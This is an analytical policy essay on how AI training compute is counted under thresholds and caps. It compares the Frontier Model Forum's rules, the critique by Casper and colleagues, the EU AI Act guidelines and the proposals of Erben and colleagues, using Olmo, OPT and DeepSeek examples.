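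The Olmo 3 figures show how hard it is to tell afterwards why two compute estimates differ. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens took 1.05 million H100 hours. The design formula gives 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the hardware formula, at an assumed 40% utilisation, gives 1.5 × 10²⁴, or 1.3 times as much. Repeated steps could explain part of the difference, but so could utilisation below 40% throughout the run. If Ai2 instead calculated utilisation by dividing the design figure by the chips' peak output, it would get 31% and the two methods would agree exactly, regardless of what happened during the run.

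This gap is close to the average of 1.4 times that Erben and colleagues give for 23 models, though the models varied a lot, with a reported spread of ±0.68. Restarts are only one possible cause, and in some cases a minor one. The same study cites an estimate that failures cut utilisation by about 1% in the training of Llama 3. Errors in the assumed utilisation or peak speed can easily have a larger effect, as can differences in which stages of training each estimate covers.

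Even very recent work varies in which training stages it counts. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares the model's training compute with that of several competitors. It takes all the figures from the design formula and describes them as estimates, not measured totals. For its own model, it counts pre-training, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. For one competitor it counts only a single late stage, and for another only mid-training. These differences are harmless in a chart with footnotes, but under a cap, every developer would need to count the same stages.

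Erben and colleagues suggest calculating compute both ways and taking the harmonic mean, which lies a little closer to the lower figure. For the OPT example this gives about 3.28 × 10²³ FLOP. This would be a reasonable way to reduce measurement error if both methods measured the same thing. But when the difference between the two figures comes from lost steps, the mean counts slightly less than half of those steps, which fits neither a rule that counts restarts nor one that excludes them.

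### How large sweeps and scaling experiments are

A single development run usually uses a tiny fraction of the energy of the final run. The 2025 Ai2 record lists 156 development runs in the 13-billion-parameter group, averaging 0.74 MWh each. Final training of OLMo 2 13B took 230 MWh, about 310 times as much. But the 156 development runs together used 116 MWh, about half as much as the final run. The 375 runs in the 7-billion-parameter group also averaged about a three-hundredth of the energy used in the final training of OLMo 2 7B.

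Scaling experiments can be even smaller relative to the model they serve. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta chose the size of Llama 3.1 405B by training models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each and extrapolating the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest of these runs used about 1/3,800 of the final run's compute, so a hundred runs of that size would have added less than 3%.

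The best-known study of this kind dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind investigated how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the design formula, Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the experiments averaged 0.25% of that, 400 of them would have used as much compute as Chinchilla. The number of runs is therefore a poor guide to the share of compute that went to experiments unless their sizes are also known.

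A sweep of 32 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the full-size model would use 32 times the compute of the final run. Developers avoid this by searching on a small model, but the best settings there are not always the best for the final model. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes as the layers get wider, because the same learning rate then changes a layer's output by a different amount.

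In 2022, Yang and colleagues used a method called µP to keep the best learning rate nearly constant across networks of different widths. It adjusts each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that a training step has about the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. A developer can then find the best learning rate on a small model and copy it to a large one.

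*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) cites an example in which a hyperparameter search on a model with about 40 million parameters added roughly 7% to the compute used to train a model with 6.7 billion. One extra run of the large model would have added 100%. On the same number of tokens, a run of the small model uses about 1/170 as much compute as a run of the large one, so 7% is enough for about 12 full-length runs of the small model or many more short ones.

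*Predictable Scale* (2025) goes a step further and offers a formula meant to replace most of the search. Li and colleagues trained about 3,700 models with different sizes, amounts of data and settings, and fitted curves to the best results. They call the outcome Step Law:

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

For a model with 1 billion parameters (N) and 20 billion training tokens (D), the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.001 and a batch size of about 440,000 tokens. The 32-run sweep in the first section was meant to find these two settings, so a developer who trusts the formula could skip the sweep.

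The study took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, though an average run took only about 270 GPU-hours. The total is two-thirds as many GPU-hours as all of Olmo 3's final runs and over a third of the number behind DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost. A cap that counts experiments would count all of these hours against the developer that ran the study, while everyone who read the paper could use the result without repeating the runs. This might discourage developers from publishing, or from doing such work at all if they can wait for somebody else to do it.

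Neither method can fully replace sweeps. The best learning rate also depends on the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and on how the learning rate falls during training, so a developer who changes either may need to search again. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* recalibrates the formula for models with fewer than 59 million parameters, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on it at every scale.

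Learning rate and batch size are only part of what developers experiment on. They have no comparable formula for choosing which documents to train on or how to reward a model in reinforcement learning. Mid-training and data mixing alone took 2.4 million development hours for Olmo 3, and more efficient sweeps would not have removed much of that. An exemption limited to true hyperparameter sweeps would probably cover little compute, while a wider exemption for "experiments" would cover most of what Ai2 used.

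### Telling a restart, an abandoned run and an experiment apart

The simplest evidence is which checkpoint each job loaded. After a restart, a new job loads a checkpoint from the same run and continues with the same settings, and its later steps contribute to the released weights. An auditor with the job logs could trace the chain of checkpoints back from the released model. Anything outside that chain would be a lost step, an abandoned run or an experiment.

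The logs are less useful for separating failed runs from sweeps. In both cases the developer trained weights and then made no further use of them. The difference is whether the developer originally meant to release them, which has to be inferred. A run on the developer's largest cluster, with a learning rate set to fall gradually over 300 billion tokens, was probably meant for release even if it stopped after 100 billion. There may be no such clue for smaller runs. Ai2 reports failed runs and ablations as one figure, and it had little reason to separate them because it was measuring environmental impact.

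Some runs don't fit any of the three labels. When OPT's training became unstable, Zhang and colleagues switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall and switched back. This was an experiment, but it took place inside the final run and on the full cluster. They also repeatedly went back to an earlier checkpoint and restarted with a lower learning rate. These restarts are hard to classify because each one changed a setting and discarded the steps already trained after the checkpoint.

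Runs from a sweep can also become part of the final model. For the supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 trained two versions with different learning rates, at about 9,000 GPU-hours each, and merged them. Morrison and colleagues therefore list both as final runs. If Ai2 had kept only the better version, the other would presumably have been listed as development, even though the compute would have been the same.

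A run's label may also change after release. *Olmo 3* reports that once the model was out, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues list only 96,000 for all the final reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, so their figure can't include the whole extension. If the extra training had not improved the model, those hours would have gone to an abandoned run.

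Unreleased models cause a similar problem in the 2025 record. Six of the models listed under final training, including one with 7 billion parameters, were for internal experiments. They used 84 of the 913 MWh listed there. Counting them as development would raise development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%.

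## The Frontier Model Forum and its critics on discarded branches

Ai2 counted two fine-tuning runs for Olmo 3 as final training because it merged both into the released model. If it had discarded one, the Frontier Model Forum's counting rule would have excluded that run from the compute total. The Forum is an AI industry body that started in 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

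The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The Forum's *Publications* page dates the brief to 2 May 2024 and, as of autumn 2025, listed no later brief on compute. As of June 2026, the brief's text showed no sign of revision.

The Forum wrote the rule for thresholds. The Forum treats compute as a stand-in for capability until regulators can measure capability more directly, so it tries to exclude operations that do not make the model more capable. For example, it excludes recomputation. Developers often save memory by deleting intermediate results during training and calculating them again when needed. Recalculating all of them would add about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or a third more compute,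 for the same model.

Discarded branches are a harder case than recomputation. The weights are gone, but the developer compared them with the version it kept, and that comparison influenced what it released. Some information from the branch therefore reached the final model, if only through that choice. The word "explicitly" in the Forum's reason seems to allow for this.

The brief also accepts two methods of measurement that can give different totals when branches are discarded. The Forum often prefers the design formula, which leaves discarded branches out, but it allows a rough estimate from total chip-days and peak speed, which could include them. The difference could be far larger than the 5% error that the Forum tolerates in approximations, since one full-size discarded version doubles the total.

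### Counting everything a project used

The most direct challenge to the Forum comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), who argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that the Forum's exclusions would let developers keep large parts of their work out of regulators' sight. The Forum represents companies that the rules would bind, while its critics have ties to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Schreier works there, and the institute funds Casper and Bailey through a fellowship.

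Their first principle, in the version of February 2025, is to count all the compute a developer expends in developing a model. This includes three kinds of work that a narrower rule might leave out:

- operations that the model did not need in theory, such as multiplications by zero
- work at some distance from the model's own training, such as preparing a dataset or training a teacher for distillation
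- versions that the developer trained, compared with others and rejected.

A later version of the paper appears to narrow the principle to compute upstream of the final AI system, while still objecting to the Forum's exclusion of discarded branches. These positions are compatible only if a rejected version counts as upstream of the version chosen over it. That reading is reasonable, because the developer would not have known which version to release without training the others. But it would mean that "upstream" excludes very little, since almost any experiment that informed a decision would qualify.

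The main argument is that a rule attaching duties to a compute figure gives developers a reason to lower that figure, which they can do by moving work into whatever category is exempt. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which existing rules often fail to count. The Forum's brief does not mention distillation or synthetic data, so a developer could claim that a large model it never released was a discarded version, even if that model had generated much of the released model's training data.

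Casper and colleagues exempt models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others from the compute count, partly because nobody may know how much compute went into them. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train it as a free resource. To prevent this, they suggest counting anything the same developer released openly in, for example, the six months before the project began. They also want separate thresholds for cost and compute because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by paying people to write data, which takes no FLOP, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheaper but takes many.

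### DeepSeek-V3's reported cost

Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Casper and colleagues call this figure misleadingly low. They write that it leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from which V3 was partly distilled.

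Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's caveat that its figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects criticised "the cited numbers" but later added a note that it mostly meant the public's reaction to them.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 depend on each other, so their costs overlap. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is V3 after pre-training but before post-training. DeepSeek also used V3 to judge pairs of answers, and trained one of R1's reward models on 66,000 of those pairs. It then used R1 to produce data for V3's post-training. DeepSeek published V3 first, so it presumably used an earlier, internal version of R1 for this.

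Casper and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had not reported what R1 cost. It has since published the hours:

| Stage | Chips × hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a preliminary reasoning model | 512 × 198 | 101,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 |
| Making training data | | 5,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 |

This is about 5% of V3's hours, or $0.3 million at the same price. Adding it to V3's reported cost gives $5.87 million. If the internal teacher took a similar amount of training and also started from V3-Base, distillation wouldn't make V3's true cost "much greater" than DeepSeek reported. Adding R1's full cost, base model included, would count V3's pre-training twice. If the teacher had instead been built on another large model, that model's pre-training would be an additional cost.

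Casper and colleagues may still be right about the total, because of the experiments DeepSeek excluded. If DeepSeek had used as many development hours per final-run hour as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, V3 would have cost about $31 million. DeepSeek has not published a count of these experiments, and a company with different methods could have needed far fewer or far more. Still, the example supports counting experiments more than counting the teacher.

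The R1 figure carries the opposite risk, because someone who read only the 147,000 hours might conclude that a leading reasoning model cost $0.3 million to train. The Forum's rule would count V3-Base's pre-training in R1's total, since R1 contains V3-Base's weights. But it would leave out DeepSeek's preparatory runs for R1 on a model with 30 billion parameters.

### Work done only to reduce risks

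A rule that counts everything could discourage developers from making their models safer. Casper and colleagues therefore exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. A developer would have to justify the exemption in a report that others could audit.

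Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training. They argue that it is often hard to tell whether a technique improves safety or capability, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. An exemption would then make the compute count a less useful guide to capability. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, including the risk that developers present capabilities work as safety work, but think auditable justifications can limit it.

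R1's training is a good test of the exemption. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, and that step might qualify. But DeepSeek then used rewards for harmlessness in a reinforcement learning stage that also trained R1 to be more helpful and to reason better. The stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Because the same updates served several purposes, none of the computation in those 400 steps was solely for safety. The whole stage would count under Casper and colleagues' wording of the exemption.

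A separate experiment is easier to classify. A developer might train ten small models to compare ways of making them refuse dangerous requests, then discard them. The Forum would not count these runs because they were discarded. Casper and colleagues would exclude them because of their purpose, provided the developer could show that the experiment did not also improve capabilities. If the runs also revealed a better way to fine-tune models in general, they would no longer qualify for that exclusion, and the developer might learn this only after completing them.

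The exemption is riskier under a cap than under a threshold. A developer far above a threshold gains nothing by relabelling a few experiments, because its duties stay the same. Under a binding cap, every operation it relabels as safety work frees another for capabilities research. Without the exemption, though, safety experiments would take compute away from the developer's next model, and a company under commercial pressure might well cut them first. A narrow exemption is still worth having, but an auditor would need to see what each experiment was designed to measure and what the developer later did with the result.

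### Keeping the best of k versions

The disagreement over discarded branches is easier to assess with a simple model. Suppose a developer trains k versions of a model, using C FLOP for each, and releases the one with the highest score. The Forum would count C, and Casper and colleagues would count k × C. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then:

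expected best score = average score + e(k) × σ

The value of e(k) is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Returns diminish quickly, since going from ten versions to a hundred adds less than one standard deviation.

To compare this gain with the compute spent, let b be the number of points that the score rises when a developer uses ten times as much compute in a single run. A single run would then match the best of k versions if it used:

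equivalent compute = C × 10^(e(k) × σ ÷ b)

If b is 10 points, σ is half a point, and the versions differ only in their random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the data), the best of ten versions is expected to score about 0.8 points above average. A single run could achieve the same gain with 1.2 × C. σ could be much larger if the versions differ in method.

| Versions trained | Compute used | Equivalent compute, σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
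|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2C | 1.1C | 1.9C | 3.7C |
| 10 | 10C | 1.2C | 5.9C | 35C |
| 100 | 100C | 1.3C | 18C | 320C |

(The values of b and σ are illustrative, not measurements.)

For versions that differ only by seed, the Forum's figure of C is close to the equivalent compute, and 10C is much too high. For ten versions that differ in method, the equivalent compute is more than the search actually used once σ exceeds about 6.5 points, so even Casper and colleagues' count would be too low.

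The model leaves out benchmark noise, so the version with the highest score may just have been lucky. If noise varies as much as true quality does, the expected true gain from ten versions falls from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations. The model also assumes that quality is normally distributed, which is a poor description of new methods. Most of them probably do little or make performance worse, while a few help a great deal. The figures for a hundred versions depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution.

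Developers seldom test ten methods at full size. Suppose each test takes a three-hundredth of the final run's compute, about the average for development runs in Ai2's earlier record. Ten tests then take about 3% of that run's compute. If one of them finds a method that reaches the same score with 20% less compute, the developer saves six times the compute used by the tests on the first large run, and can save more on later models if the method works for them too. A lucky seed offers no such benefit because it does not carry over to a different model.

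### What each rule rewards

The Forum's count measures one model's capability well when the discarded runs are repeated seeds, and less well when they are a search over methods. Under the Forum's rule, a model trained with a much better method counts the same as an ordinary model of size C. Adding the discarded runs would raise the figure, but the increase would depend on how long the developer searched rather than on what it found.

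It would make more sense to lower a threshold as methods improve than to count the compute used in failed attempts. Casper and colleagues want regulators to update thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The critics have a stronger argument about incentives. If discarded versions don't count against the cap, a developer that may not train a larger model can still train many versions and keep the best. If the versions differ only in their random seeds, this takes a lot of compute for a small gain in capability, so few developers would bother unless a cap left them no better use for their chips. The incentive to expand a search over methods would be much stronger, since such a search is worth doing even without a cap.

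Counting compute by project also leaves a loophole. Casper and colleagues admit that basic research is a grey area, because a company's projects are never fully separate and it may develop a technique long before deciding which model will use it. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments that inform one large model and nine small ones. Counting all of it toward each model would count the same work ten times. An equal split would assign only 10²⁵ FLOP to the large model, and the developer could reduce that further by releasing more small models.

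They propose an itemised report in which the developer lists its compute and justifies each estimate and exemption. This would at least make such a split visible. It would also correct outside estimates. Erben and colleagues cite one that put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute, whereas DeepSeek's published hours suggest about 5%.

Small projects already count compute this way. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares ways of training reasoning models, includes in its GPU-hours a sweep over four values of one setting and the selection of the final checkpoint. But for some competing methods, it has to estimate the hours from published training scripts, which would not normally show how many settings those teams tried first. A regulator comparing reports from several developers would have the same problem unless all of them listed their sweeps.

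Counting a developer's total compute avoids the question of which model an experiment belongs to, and is easier for an outsider to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud provider can estimate a customer's total compute without knowing what the customer is running, and that this total is an upper limit on any single job. The total might include compute used to serve the customer's own users, which a cap on development would have to subtract. If the total was below the cap even before that subtraction, the provider's records could show that the developer had complied, provided it had no chips elsewhere. An auditor would still need the developer's own logs to confirm that a particular run was discarded.

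## What the European Union's guidelines count and leave out

Developers that offer large AI models in the European Union already have to estimate training compute, and the European Commission has published guidance on how to treat failed experiments. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest this presumption but has to show that its model is an exception.

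The meaning of "cumulative" comes from recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. The term covers whatever a developer does before deployment that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Taken literally, this would include a hyperparameter sweep, since a developer runs one to improve its next model. It would also include an ablation used to decide how to train that model. Basic research with no particular model in view probably falls outside the definition.

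The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a narrower reading, which leaves out most experiments. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so it is unlikely to take action against a developer that follows them. A court could still read recital 111 more broadly.

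The counting rules appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's own publication page offers only the version of 18 July 2025. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change in it to how developers count compute. (Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the guidelines themselves, which conflict with the Commission's page and look like mistakes.)

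The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as concerning safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. The requests don't indicate how the Commission would handle a disputed compute count.

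### Two definitions of training compute

Paragraph 118 of the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. To find out whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer has to use the broader, cumulative figure.

The narrower definition matters for small models because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²² FLOP to train a model and another 5 × 10²² to generate private training data for it. The narrow count includes only the 8 × 10²², which is below the threshold, but the cumulative count is 1.3 × 10²³, which exceeds it. Experiments rarely count under the narrower definition because they update the parameters of a different model.

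For the cumulative count, paragraph 119 has a general rule: developers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission then gives examples of compute that a developer need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
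- work that improves capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans"
- training the parent, or teacher, model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

The Commission warns that this list may change as technology evolves. The third item covers most experiments. Its two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer throws away.

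### Rejected samples and failed experiments

If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, paragraph 120 of the European Commission's guidelines requires it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission reasons that the developer could not have selected the best 10 without generating the other 90.

Rejected samples can account for most of the total compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If a developer generates 100 equally long samples and trains a model of the same size as the generator on the 10 it keeps, generation takes over three times as much compute as training. Counting only the samples kept would reduce the compute counted for generation by nine-tenths.

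Now suppose the developer generates the same 100 samples, trains a small test model on them, finds that they do not help and deletes them. None of this compute counts. The developer has learned that this way of making data does not work, but that knowledge affects the next model only through people's decisions about what to try instead.

The two rules are reasonable separately, but together they mean that a small change in what a developer keeps can cause a large jump in what counts. If the developer had kept a single sample for the final training set, all 100 would have counted.

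It can also be hard to tell which rule applies. A developer might try ten ways of writing practice problems, generate ten samples with each, and train only on those from the best method. This could be described as one batch of 100 samples with 90 rejected, or as one successful experiment and nine failures. The first description gives a count ten times as high as the second, even though the operations are the same.

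One sensible test would be how the developer made the selection. If a scoring program ranked all 100 samples together and took the top ten, the case matches the Commission's example. If a researcher compared the ten methods and chose one, the other nine contributed through that researcher's judgement. However, developers could easily arrange their work to fit either description, and the guidelines do not define "experiment".

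### Restarts, sweeps and ablations

Training steps lost in a restart do not fit well under either the general rule or the exclusion for compute that only taught people something. They did not contribute to the released model's capabilities, and they usually taught nobody anything.

The European Commission's two estimation methods do not settle whether lost steps count. As in the OPT-175B example, a count based on chip-hours can include them, while the design formula leaves them out. The Commission also allows a more general architecture method based on the number of passes made during training, which can include the extra passes from repeated steps.

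Repeating steps lost to a failure is most like recomputation, which the Commission leaves out. In both cases the chips repeat work without making the model better, so a developer could reasonably omit the lost steps. Including them would rarely change whether a model crosses the threshold, because the Commission allows an error of 30% and the losses estimated earlier for OPT-175B and Llama 3.1 405B were below 10%.

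A hyperparameter sweep on small models is easier to classify. If researchers read the results and choose the settings, the compute has contributed only through what they learned. The European Commission gives more efficient training techniques as an example. A good learning rate is a narrower lesson, but the wording does not limit the exclusion to generally useful techniques.

A sweep on full-size models may or may not count. Paragraph 121 requires a developer to include the training behind any weights it merges, so both of the fine-tuning runs that Ai2 merged for Olmo 3 would count. If Ai2 had kept only the better one, the other might have been just a lesson for its researchers, or something like a rejected data sample. A developer that trains ten versions and lets a program release the highest scorer is selecting models the way the Commission's example selects data. The guidelines do not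 mention this situation, on which the Frontier Model Forum and its critics disagree.

Ablations are the clearest exclusion, because only the researcher's finding goes any further.

Ai2's accounts show why it makes sense to leave such work out of a threshold. At 30% to 40% utilisation, Olmo 3's final runs took 1.6 to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below 10²⁵. All the H100 hours, including ablations, sweeps and failed runs, would come to 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These totals cover a family of models, and the development work may have run at lower utilisation. Still, counting development work could have brought a non-profit's 32-billion-parameter model close to a threshold meant for the most advanced systems.

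### Abandoned runs that feed the next model

If a developer abandons a large run but starts the next one from its weights, the earlier training counts. Paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines lists weight initialisation as one way existing weights become part of a new model.

Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, goes back to the checkpoint at 4 × 10²⁴, and uses another 7 × 10²⁴ to finish the model. The count is 4 × 10²⁴ plus 7 × 10²⁴, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the developer must notify the Commission. If it had started again from random weights, the count would have been only 7 × 10²⁴. The discarded 2 × 10²⁴ after the checkpoint raises the same question as a restart, although here the developer may have learned something from what went wrong.

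The developer would also have to notice that its total had changed. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and asks those below the threshold to keep monitoring it afterwards. Deciding to reuse an old checkpoint could therefore trigger an unplanned notification.

An abandoned model can also contribute to another model through its outputs. A developer might spend 10²⁶ FLOP training a model with 500 billion parameters, decide not to release it, and use it to write a trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model. Generating the data would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, all of which counts toward the smaller model's compute.

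The 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the abandoned model probably does not count. The European Commission explicitly excludes the parent model's training in cases of distillation, but its guidelines do not specify whether "distillation" covers every case in which one model trains on another's text. If it does not, the general rule could require counting all 10²⁶ FLOP, because the abandoned run contributed to the smaller model's capabilities directly rather than through lessons people learned from it. Developers therefore have a reason to call the arrangement distillation.

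Publishing the trillion tokens would remove even the 10²⁴ FLOP from the count, since the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data. It exempts such data because they may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Epoch AI objects that leaving out the teacher's training compute makes the student look like a much smaller project than it was. Its example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, but needed only 3% of BERT's training compute. The objection is strong where the same developer trained both models. Under the Commission's rule, two equally capable models could have very different compute counts because only one learned from a teacher.

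### Experiments that AI agents run

The exclusion for lessons "learnt by humans" assumes that a person reads the results. If AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) choose the learning rates to test, launch the runs, compare the scores and write the best setting into the next model's configuration, no human has learned anything from the runs.

Read literally, the European Commission's exclusion does not apply to the sweep of 32 runs. The sweep contributed to the model's capabilities, so it counts under the general rule, though the same runs would have been exempt if a researcher had read the results.

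There are fair arguments against the literal reading. The Commission offers its list as examples, so a developer could argue that a lesson learned by an agent is close enough to the listed cases. Having a machine rather than a person choose the learning rate also doesn't make the final model more capable. If the count is meant to indicate capability, it is odd for it to depend on whether a person or a machine read the scores.

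On the other side, the word "only" suggests that the Commission meant to exempt compute that affects the model entirely through people. The Commission counts rejected synthetic samples, where the link to the model is usually automatic. An automated sweep is more like that process than like a research project whose findings someone has to understand and apply. The literal reading also fits recital 111 better, because the agents ran the sweep to improve the model. That reading seems the better interpretation of the current wording, but the guidelines do not settle the matter.

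Most real cases will be less clear. A researcher might set the goal and approve the final choice, or glance at a summary after the agents have already started the next run. If approval were enough for the lesson to count as human, a developer could exempt any amount of automated research by having an employee read and sign one page. A stricter test would require evidence that the person could have chosen differently and had enough information to do so.

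It is also unclear whether the agents' own computation counts. The agents generate text when they plan experiments and write code, but that text does not become training data. If the sweep counts because it contributed to capabilities without a human drawing lessons from it, the compute the agents used to design it should presumably count too. The guidelines also have no method for dividing compute between models when one set of findings improves several of them.

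A single sweep of the size described earlier, 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, is less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold, but a large automated research programme could reach it. OpenAI used perhaps 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP outside final runs in 2024, and less than 1% of that would equal the threshold. How much compute the literal reading would affect depends on how much research a company leaves to its agents, which company accounts do not show.

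What the guidelines count and leave out seldom changes whether a frontier developer crosses the threshold, since its final run alone may well exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. But if a cap copied the Commission's wording, any experiment that the developer could attribute to a human would not count against its limit.

### The two questions in the Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on who learns from an experiment. They wrote as members of a pool of outside experts whose advice the Commission took into account in its guidelines, but their study does not represent the Commission's position. For any doubtful technique, they ask two questions:

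1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for that model which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question covers processes that a developer cannot easily reuse for another model. The guidelines' examples include self-play, adversarial examples (inputs designed to exploit the model's current weaknesses) and active learning, where the developer chooses training data based on what the model currently gets wrong.

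Discarded branches normally fail both tests, and Erben and colleagues advise regulators to ignore them. The Commission reaches a similar result for many branches through the exclusion for human lessons, but its guidelines have no rule for discarded branches as such. The two approaches compare as follows on the six cases:

| Case | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps lost in a restart | Unclear, probably no | No, but a hardware estimate may include them |
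| Small sweep read by researchers | No | No |
| Ablation | No | No |
| Abandoned run whose weights start the next run | Yes, up to the checkpoint | Yes, up to the checkpoint |
| Abandoned run whose outputs become training data | Generation yes, unless public; training probably no | Training no; generation only if tied to the new model's state |
| Sweep that AI agents design and read | Yes on a literal reading | No |

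(The entries for Erben and colleagues apply their two questions, since they do not discuss every case by name.)

The last row supports using their test to measure one model's capability, because changing the reader does not change the answer. The test could still give a positive answer if agents adjusted the training data during the final run in response to the model's mistakes, which would be active learning whether a person or a program chose the adjustments.

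The largest practical difference concerns synthetic data. Erben and colleagues illustrate their approach with Tülu 405B, another Ai2 model. To create data for a form of preference tuning, Ai2 had several models answer a set of prompts and another model grade the answers, then turned some of the answers into pairs of better and worse responses.

They class the prompts, answers, grades and pairs as reusable synthetic data because another developer could use them to train a different model. They treat the probabilities that the model being trained assigned to those answers as specific to that model. Whether or not the data is reusable, the Commission would require a developer that kept the answers private to count the compute used to generate all of them, including answers it never put into a pair.

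This difference could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and 5 × 10²⁴ for generating private but reusable data, the Commission would count 1.1 × 10²⁵ and Erben and colleagues only 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission probably had little choice, because recital 111 names synthetic data generation. Its approach is also harder to evade, since a developer cannot lower the count by moving work from training into preparing private data.

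Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months.

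To change the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission must adopt a delegated act, a legal measure that the AI Act empowers it to make. The counting rules are in guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw. It could therefore raise or lower the number of models above the threshold by changing what counts.

### Small omissions and the 30% margin

The European Commission lets developers use any method to estimate compute, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits, which can make it look more exact than it is. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

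Erben and colleagues' main proposed rule is to report the geometric mean of the hardware and design estimates, which is usually close to the harmonic mean mentioned earlier. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one, and both estimates fall within 30% of the reported number. A developer that reported the lower estimate would be outside the Commission's margin if the higher one were correct.

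The guidelines also say that developers need not track minor techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. The 20% figure is roughly the error that remains after combining the two estimates. It applies to the techniques' combined compute, so a developer cannot leave out five that use 15% each.

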